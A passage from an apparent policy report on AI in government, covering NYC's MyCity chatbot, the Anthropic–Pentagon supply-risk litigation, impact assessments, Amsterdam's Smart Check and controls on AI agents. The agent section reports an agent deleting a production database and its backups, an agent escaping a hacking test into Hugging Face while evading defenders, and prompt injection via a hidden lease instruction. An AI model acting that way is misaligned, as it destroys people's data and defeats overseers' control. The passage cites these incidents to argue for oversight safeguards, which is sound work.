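New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised businesses to break the law, was a failure of testing. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform with a contractor, Nuvalence. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, told a panel that government could not risk a mistake like the one made by Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. On the same panel, Nuvalence's co-founder said that every conversation with Kim's team had been about "How do we get to yes?", with concerns treated as something to work through rather than a reason to slow down (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

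Both partners wanted the chatbot to go live, and journalists from The Markup and THE CITY exposed its errors. Testing it took little technical skill: a city lawyer could have asked it a hundred questions about local law, including whether an employer may take a share of tips, and marked the answers. The city depended on its contractor for software engineering, but it already had the legal knowledge to judge the product.

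In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the chatbot. Its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The wider MyCity project had cost $100 million, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* criticised its project management and contract oversight.

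The city has since begun to bring skills in-house. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026) announced five teams of technologists to work alongside city agencies, with the first building an online complaint portal. One team has support from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. If the teams leave once a service is running, the agencies will again depend on outsiders to maintain it.

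### Dependence on supply: agencies that lost Claude

An office can also lose a system it relies on when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its price or retires a model, or when the government orders the office to stop using it. On 27 February 2026, US President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the agency that runs the government's shared AI platform suspended Anthropic's models at once. Within a week, the Treasury had removed them from its systems and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An exit plan written before the department signed up would already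 have listed both. The Defense Department, which relied on Claude for military work, gave its units 180 days to remove it.

The switch was easier because rival models were available. One Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Switching would be harder for an office that has built its forms, training and records around a single product, no matter who cuts off the supply.

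### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The order grew out of a dispute over what the department could do with Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

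Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might compromise national security systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused, and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures that afternoon. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

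The formal designation followed on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence purchasing law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| View of the evidence | Officials were punishing public criticism | Claude might fail or refuse during an operation |
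| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Department may exclude Anthropic |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied partly on the fact that Anthropic cannot change a model, shut it down or see what users type after delivering it for the department's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

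The D.C. Circuit appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a deployed version.

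The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". All large language models are unpredictable to some degree, and all companies that sell them train them. If those facts are enough to justify excluding a supplier, the law gives officials little guidance about whom they may exclude.

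The appeals court ruled two to one, and the exclusion stands for now. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

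### Should a supplier be able to forbid lawful uses?

Neither ruling answers this question. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, and even critics of her ruling accept that a company may turn the government down. The case is harder when a supplier wants the contract but also wants to keep the limits.

The argument for leaving limits to the law starts from democratic authority, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) also stresses the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. One of Hegseth's under secretaries said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander could hardly rely on that during an operation.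 A government with twenty suppliers might also face twenty different lists of forbidden uses.

Supporters of supplier limits reply that a company knows its model's weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a use can be lawful only because legislators never considered it. Seventeen former national security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that companies will avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can get them excluded.

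Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on a claim about reliability, which the department could test. It resembles a crane maker's load limit, and a buyer who ignores such a limit should at least have evidence that it is wrong. The limit on surveillance rests on a view about citizens' rights. An AI company has no special authority on citizens' rights, although it is as free as anyone else to refuse to help.

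The power of a supplier's refusal depends on what alternatives the government has. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal was far from a veto. But the same competition weakens the protection a supplier's limits offer, because the government can turn to a supplier without them. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If Americans need protection from mass surveillance, legislation would provide it whichever model the government buys.

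Until such a law exists, supplier limits do some good if buyers know them in advance. A supplier could state its limits before the department awards the contract and promise not to add others during it, and a court could settle disputes over what the limits mean. The department could then reject the offer or plan around the limits.

### What US purchasing rules require

By contrast, a memorandum Hegseth issued in January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" provision in every Defense Department contract for AI services. The provision removes one kind of dependence on suppliers, but it does not help the department understand or replace a model.

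The main guidance for AI outside national security systems is a purchasing memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to keep suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also calls for terms that make it easier to change supplier, such as portable data and models, transfer of knowledge to agency staff, and clear prices. These terms address the kinds of dependence that caused trouble in New York and after Trump's order. But the memorandum gives an affected person no right to an explanation from the supplier, so the agency has to secure one in the contract.

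A housing office could protect itself with a few plain terms in its contract with a software supplier. The contract would give the office the right to show a claimant and a court how the software reached a result, and the office's own lawyers would test the software before the office paid for it. The supplier would give notice of every update and keep the old version available until the office had tested the new one. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but several could buy together.

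### Whether open models or public ownership would help

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An office with its own copy keeps the model even if the supplier withdraws it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that such models can let public bodies process sensitive data in ways that proprietary models do not, though public bodies may not use them for that purpose.

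Open weights do less to reduce the other kinds of dependence. The developer still chooses the training data and may not disclose it. A tenant cannot learn from a neural network's published parameters why the office refused her claim. Running a model also takes more skill than renting access to one, so a city that could not test a contractor's chatbot would probably struggle to run its own.

Public ownership would let an office inspect and change its software, and no supplier could claim trade secrecy, as one did in Houston. The office might still not understand the software, since the Dutch tax authority ran its own systems and could not trace their rules. Public ownership also would not have kept Claude available to civilian agencies after Trump's order, because a president can forbid the use of state-owned software too.

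## Assessments, registers and audits of government systems

Contract terms help an office that has already decided to buy software, but someone outside the purchase should decide whether the office uses it at all. Under *institutional oversight*, organisations control a system through prior approval, assessment, publication and audit. A caseworker who reviews single files can stop one wrong refusal, while a city council can reject the whole program and an audit office can find that the program has wrongly refused people for a year.

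### Green's proposal

Green wants institutional oversight to replace human review as the main safeguard for algorithms in high-stakes government decisions. An agency would have to write a report justifying the system, and could not use the system until the public, or a body accountable to the public, had reviewed the report and given approval. Officials could still review cases, but the agency would have to show that their review helps.

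The report begins with *red lines*, uses that no gain in accuracy can justify. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. If a system crosses no red line, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust depends on accurate and fair results in tests on the task itself, and it requires that outsiders can examine the algorithm's code, training data and development. The agency needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

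| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | People decide; software assists only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm trustworthy | Software decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; software assists only if research shows a benefit |

In a housing benefit office, calculating an amount from verified income belongs in the bottom left cell, because the law leaves no choice and testers know the right answers. An official should decide whether a hospital stay excuses a late claim, because that takes judgement. Fraud scores are harder to place. The score is only a prediction, but deciding whether to investigate a family also means weighing the distress it would cause. Green would accept machine learning for pure prediction, but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other aims.

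If officials and software are to work together, the report must also include the results of Green's trials with volunteers and staff.

Green bases the public stage on existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They publish a report on its uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead use the public comment procedure they already follow for regulations.

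An agency head who has signed such a report will find it harder to blame a caseworker later. In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required either experiments with staff or public approval.

Approval is only as reliable as the report it is based on, though. The cabinet that approved Robodebt had been misled, and a minister had allowed this to happen. Under Green's scheme, the agency that wants the system also writes the report, and a councillor with one evening to read it is unlikely to spot a flaw in the test data. The scheme would be stronger if someone independent repeated the agency's tests before the vote.

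### How existing instruments compare

Governments already have partial versions of both stages.

| Instrument | What the authority must show | Who checks | When | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green's proposal | Evidence that the system suits the decision and that staff can oversee it | The public or an elected body | Before use | The agency may not use the system |
| Canada's directive | Answers to a scored questionnaire | The department, with experts and senior approval for riskier systems | Before use, then on a schedule | Measures within government |
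| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Expected use, risks and safeguards | The authority, which sends the result to a regulator | Before first use | Regulator's orders; fines depend on the country |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Test results and an impact assessment | The agency | Before and during use | Pause or stop, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| Dutch and UK registers | A published description | Anyone who reads it | Often after use begins | Usually nothing |
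| Public audit office | Whatever records the auditors request | Independent auditors | Usually after use begins | A public report |

### Canada's scored assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. They must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover software that only assists an official, so a department cannot avoid assessment by calling its software advisory.

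Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* themselves. The questionnaire covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The answers produce a percentage, which places the project in one of four impact levels. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale and triggers its own safeguards.

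Suppose a department plans software for housing benefit, and its answers to the assessment questionnaire earn 58% of the possible risk points. That puts the system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision, the department's most senior official must approve the system, and at least one expert must review it. But the questionnaire also awards points for precautions such as consultation and data checks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, its risk score is cut by 15%, to about 49%. The project then drops to Level II, where software may decide alone and the senior official need not approve it.

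Good preparation deserves some credit, but a tenant who wrongly loses her benefit suffers as much at a score of 49% as at 58%. It would be safer to set the level by the possible harm alone and make the precautions conditions for going ahead.

The expert review adds a second check, but the reviewers may come from within government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets departments choose experts from other government bodies, universities, civil society groups or outside companies. An official from another ministry and a researcher from a tenants' group would both qualify, but they would probably ask different questions.

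Compliance is hard to measure. In spring 2024, a database led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed about 300 federal uses of AI and automation, while departments had published roughly 20 assessments. Many of the 300 involve no decisions about people and so need no assessment, but outsiders can't easily tell how many. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists the timing of publication, periodic review and peer review among the directive's challenges.

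### Public authorities under the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers how providers design a system for human oversight, while Articles 26 and 27 cover the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires an authority to appoint competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs for at least six months. The authority must suspend use if the system endangers people's rights, and must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

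Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. They may not use a system that its provider has not registered. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read, although mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay.

Article 27 requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before an authority first uses the system. The authority describes how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they face and how officials will oversee its use. It also states what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The authority sends the result to the national regulator but need not wait for a reply. An authority that writes "a caseworker will review each refusal" has described its oversight, but Green would ask for evidence that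 caseworkers find the errors.

The European Union's 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, reduces the paperwork. The Commission's AI Office will write a questionnaire for the assessment, and authorities may avoid duplicate work by copying in relevant parts of the data protection assessment they already have to do. But a data protection assessment may reveal little about a program that handles personal data properly but applies lease law incorrectly.

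Enforcement of Article 27 is also weak. The Act's main list of breaches that carry fines includes Article 26 but not Article 27, and the 2026 law extended the list without adding Article 27. Penalties for a missing assessment therefore depend on national law, and each country also decides how far its regulator may fine public authorities.

The same law postponed the high-risk duties, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For uses such as public benefits, policing and asylum, Articles 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

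A housing office that installs a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore run it for two years and eight months without the assessment, while an office that installs the same score a month later must assess it first. This gives offices a reason to buy early and to leave a flawed design unchanged.

No compliance figures for these duties can be available before the end of 2027. The closest substitute is the OECD's finding that 14 of 36 countries already required a risk assessment before a system went live.

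### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The main US rules come from an April 2025 memorandum in which the Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that meet its "principal basis" test.

The practices are stricter in some ways than the European duties. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test a system before deployment and assess its impact both before and during use. They must train the people who oversee it and offer remedies or appeals to those it affects. If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must pause or stop it.

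The agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact and whether it complies. Its chief AI officer can waive a required practice, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must publish the waiver and the reasons for it. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB asks for information on these waivers alongside the yearly inventory. It lets agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, which keeps the list short but could hide an office's use of a general chatbot to draft refusals.

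Brookings found in 2025 that more than 85% of high-impact uses lacked some risk information. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements, so unfinished work probably explains part of this gap.

An agency can close the gap without any testing by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy did this in its April inventory for both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the risk requirements. The change may well be correct, since Copilot is mostly a general office assistant, but that depends on what the staff do with it.

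Other agencies, including the Small Business Administration, identified no high-impact uses. That agency backs loans to small firms, so an outsider would want to know how it ruled out significant effects on applicants. A short published reason for each decision that a use is not high-impact would help, because agencies must now justify waivers publicly but can avoid needing one by classifying the use differently.

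### Registers and public auditors

An *algorithm register* is a public list of the systems that authorities use. In the Netherlands, ministries, agencies and cities contribute to a national register. The United Kingdom publishes records in a standard format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Each record covers what a tool does, who is responsible for it and how it affects decisions. Neither register requires a system to be approved before it is listed.

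Both lists have been far from complete. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the UK site held only 33 records in January 2025. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI and counted 433 systems. Only 5% of them were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

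A *public audit* can find what a register leaves out, because the auditors choose what to examine and have a legal right to see the records. These powers also distinguish it from the audits that AI developers commission for themselves. In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail, and six did not meet its basic requirements. The problems included poor control over the algorithms' performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access.

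Such audits are slow and cover few systems. The court reports to parliament and cannot order an authority to switch off a system, so a damning report has an effect only if ministers or members of parliament act on it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to do nearly everything that supporters of responsible AI recommend, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

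Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications need investigation, and more than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select the applications instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The team chose a type of model that people can interpret and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but other characteristics can still correlate with them.

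The city then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
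| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last, on Dutch ones. If two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, no adjustment can equalise every measure. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible but political. An honest applicant might care more about the third measure, where the gap was much wider.

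The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do. Unlike the model, they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

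To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

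The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and had no vote, so Amsterdam completed most of Green's first stage but skipped the second.

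The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to the training data. More than half of the past investigations had found something worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction.

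Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 73 of the men and 89 of the women, a difference of 22%. Even a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not rule out a small one. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to continue testing for about a year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023.

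By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. To its credit, the process ended a system that did not work, something that took Michigan and Australia years. The pilot still exposed real applicants to needless investigations, and it may have measured less than it could have. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison for the same months, although the joint article describes a parallel human review. In a shadow run, the model would score live applications while caseworkers worked as usual. Investigators would then check samples from both the model's and the caseworkers' lists, and no one would face an investigation merely because of the model.

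The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, calls the outcome "a bit like no decision". Green notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the old method. But the scheme puts the burden of proof on the new system and does not require an office to repair the old process, even if the comparison shows it to be unfair. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

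### Paperwork, gaps and delay

Critics say offices fill in assessments to get projects approved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told the reporters that Amsterdam had used every tool in the responsible-AI kit and still went ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said questions such as what counts as bias are political, and that "you cannot put [them] into a checkbox".

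Both points support a public vote, but neither shows that assessment is useless. Smart Check ended because the city had said beforehand that the model must be fair and outperform caseworkers, and then measured both. An assessment that only lists "risk: bias; response: staff training" sets no test that a system could fail. Authorities could therefore state in advance which results would make them stop, and outsiders could repeat the measurements.

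In Amsterdam, journalists tested a city system without seeing personal data. They wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its records and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An audit office with a right to the records could check the figures directly.

Incomplete registers are easier to fix than inaccurate ones. A finance ministry could refuse to pay for unlisted software, and the AI Act's ban on using unregistered systems applies similar pressure, but neither measure guarantees that entries are truthful. The Dutch Algorithm Register's page on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, is marked out of use and was last changed in September 2025. It still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.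 It gives no pilot results, and it dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Requiring authorities to publish results within, say, three months of a pilot would make the register more useful to the next city that considers such a model.

The objection to prior approval is that it takes time and may miss what matters. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Smart Check is evidence for her argument, because it passed its tests and failed in use. If she is right, one approval before launch is not enough. A council could instead approve a shadow run, then a limited pilot, then full use, with each permission expiring unless the office reports its results.

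This would take longer, and delay can also harm people. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 claims a year and new software would wrongly refuse 200. A six-month delay would then mean 50 more wrongful refusals. If the software would instead wrongly refuse 600, the same delay would prevent 150. The office does not know which is true until it has tested the software on its own claims.

Councils could require a vote only for new uses and for changes to settings that affect payments or investigations, as with public consultation on software purchases. Offices could make other updates after repeating their tests. In Amsterdam, an early vote would have added little time to the four-year project, and a refusal in 2021 would have saved much of the money.

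## Limits on what an AI agent may do in a public office

Amsterdam could test Smart Check before launch because the model did one job, turning 15 characteristics into a score. An AI agent that handles late housing benefit applications chooses its own steps. It might read the tenant's file, compare it with tax records, write to a hospital, read the reply and write again. With three options at each of ten steps, one case would have 59,049 possible routes, and a test before launch could cover only a few of them.

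Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the agent gets 99% of its steps right and a case takes 40 steps. If the errors are independent, it will complete only about 67% of cases without a wrong step. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but an office that tested only single steps would overestimate the agent's reliability on whole cases.

Conditions also change after launch. The supplier updates the model, another agency rearranges its database, or a tenant sends a kind of document that nobody tested the agent on. The office therefore needs limits that work while the agent is running.

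### Permissions, logs and ways to stop

A *permission*, unlike an instruction, is the technical ability to read certain data or take a certain action. An office can tell an agent not to make payments, or it can give the agent no access to the payment system, and only the second still works if the agent misreads its instructions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting a whole production database and the backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

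*Reversibility* is whether the office can undo an action and its consequences. PocketOS could have undone the deletion easily if the agent had not been able to reach the backups. A benefits office has to judge reversibility from the claimant's side. Demanding back a wrong payment may be simple for the office, but it can harm families who have already spent the money, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed.

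An *action log* records each step an agent takes, including the data and permissions it uses. Software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong.

*Escalation* means that the agent stops and passes a case to a person. An office can decide in advance what triggers escalation, such as any refusal or any conflict between two records. The agent's own confidence is an unreliable trigger.

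*Suspension* stops an agent but lets the office restart it later. The office has to cut off the agent's accounts and access, because telling it to stop may not be enough. In July 2026 an AI agent in a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days and kept finding new routes as defenders closed the old ones. A benefits agent is unlikely to behave like that, but its office still needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation. The office also needs a rule for unfinished cases, such as continuing existing payments until a caseworker has looked at them.

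### Three levels of authority

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity". As Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and then make the controls stronger the more freely it acts. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, proposes a ladder of three levels. Applied to a late housing benefit claim, it looks like this:

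| Authority | What the agent may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read the file and propose whether a hospital stay excuses the delay | Access to approved data only; an official acts on the draft |
| Reversible changes | Mark a document as received or move the case to another queue | Narrow, short-lived access; a full action log; approval before any step with a larger effect |
| Binding decisions and payments | Refuse the claim or pay the arrears | Independent testing; continuous monitoring; a quick way to remove access; a rehearsed response to incidents |

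#### Drafting

An agent that only drafts can still leak data or mislead the official who reads the draft. One threat is *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads acts as an instruction. A tenant could upload a lease containing a hidden instruction to recommend approval.

At a conference in October, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet said that "you can't expect the model to protect itself". According to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), he wants controls outside the model and separate agents for separate tasks, each with only the access it needs. In the housing office, the agent that reads uploaded documents would then be unable to change records. Rojas, the Department of Agriculture official who called a human in the loop untenable, said at the same event that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges.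 An agent helping a caseworker with one claim needs only that claim's file, even though she may be able to open every file in the district.

#### Reversible changes

Reversible changes are harder to identify than they seem. The Department of Transportation counts requests for documents among the low-risk tasks it might hand to agents, but Tsipursky places any agent that communicates externally without review at the highest level. Both can be right, depending on what happens if nobody answers. A reminder without a deadline does little harm. In Michigan, an unreturned questionnaire led to a fraud finding, so sending one was already consequential.

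A change to a record can be reversed only until it spreads to other agencies, as a wrong income figure could in the Netherlands. An office could hold such changes for a day before sharing them, and let staff cancel them during that time.

#### Binding decisions and payments

Some agencies stop short of this level. The IRS, the US tax authority, uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests in several offices, including its appeals office. A Salesforce executive said the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). The IRS could back up this supplier's assurance by withholding the permissions those actions require.

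Where the law allows automatic decisions, an office could let an agent grant claims that meet every condition on verified records, and have it refer to an official any claim it would refuse. The office could also cap the number of decisions an agent makes in a day. Suppose a separate agent could refuse claims for plain reasons, such as income above the limit, and normally refused 40 a day. If the cases are independent, a cap that suspends the agent at 60 refusals would be triggered by chance about once in two years. If a faulty update made the agent refuse everyone, the cap would stop it after 60 people. But the cap would miss a fault that caused ten extra refusals a day, which would harm 2,500 people in 250 working days. Officials would have to find such a fault by examining a random sample of cases, as German tax offices do.

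National cyber security agencies from five countries are more cautious. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to introduce agents in steps and limit them to low-risk tasks. It also advises them to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a housing office that asks tenants for a document the city already holds could stop asking for it instead of using an agent to chase it.

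### How much autonomy organisations allow

The best evidence on current practice comes from interviews for the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including AI developers, companies, public bodies and academic institutions. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) report in *Putting agentic AI systems to work* that none of the 25 gave an agent unrestricted autonomy. The organisations used agents mainly for structured tasks where people could verify the result and errors were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where it waits for a person.

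This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a single checkpoint in a process of forty steps is enough for an organisation not to count as "unrestricted". The interviewees also described their own organisations, and these 25 are too varied to show what a typical benefits office does. But the pattern suggests that practitioners already separate actions by how easily they can be reversed, as the ladder requires.

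### Who watches the agent while it works

Public offices are used to approving a project and then leaving it alone. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether the existing arrangements for digital projects would suit AI agents. It draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

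The officials described specialist units for matters such as data protection and cyber security, some with the power to veto a project. Project teams contacted these units when something changed, such as the start of a project, the use of new data or the addition of a feature. Once a unit had approved the project, oversight mostly ended. Relations were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to the specialists. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

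An agent does not fit this routine because it produces events all the time. If every unusual step went to a separate data protection unit, the unit would receive more messages than it could handle. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use an agent to do most of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. Their interviewees reported better results where specialists joined the project team from the start.

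The proposal has two difficulties. Officials outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw such extra duties as a burden. The department that uses the agent also wants its backlog cleared, which makes it a poor judge of how often the agent is wrong. The housing office's caseworkers could monitor the agent daily, while a central team that reports to someone else could pick cases from the log and decide them again.

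Six interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are, and all six officials had taken a course on AI that the first author coordinated. The interviews also dealt with existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are an inference. The inference is plausible because a check made only when someone reports a change will miss changes that the agent makes by itself.

### What benchmarks can tell an office

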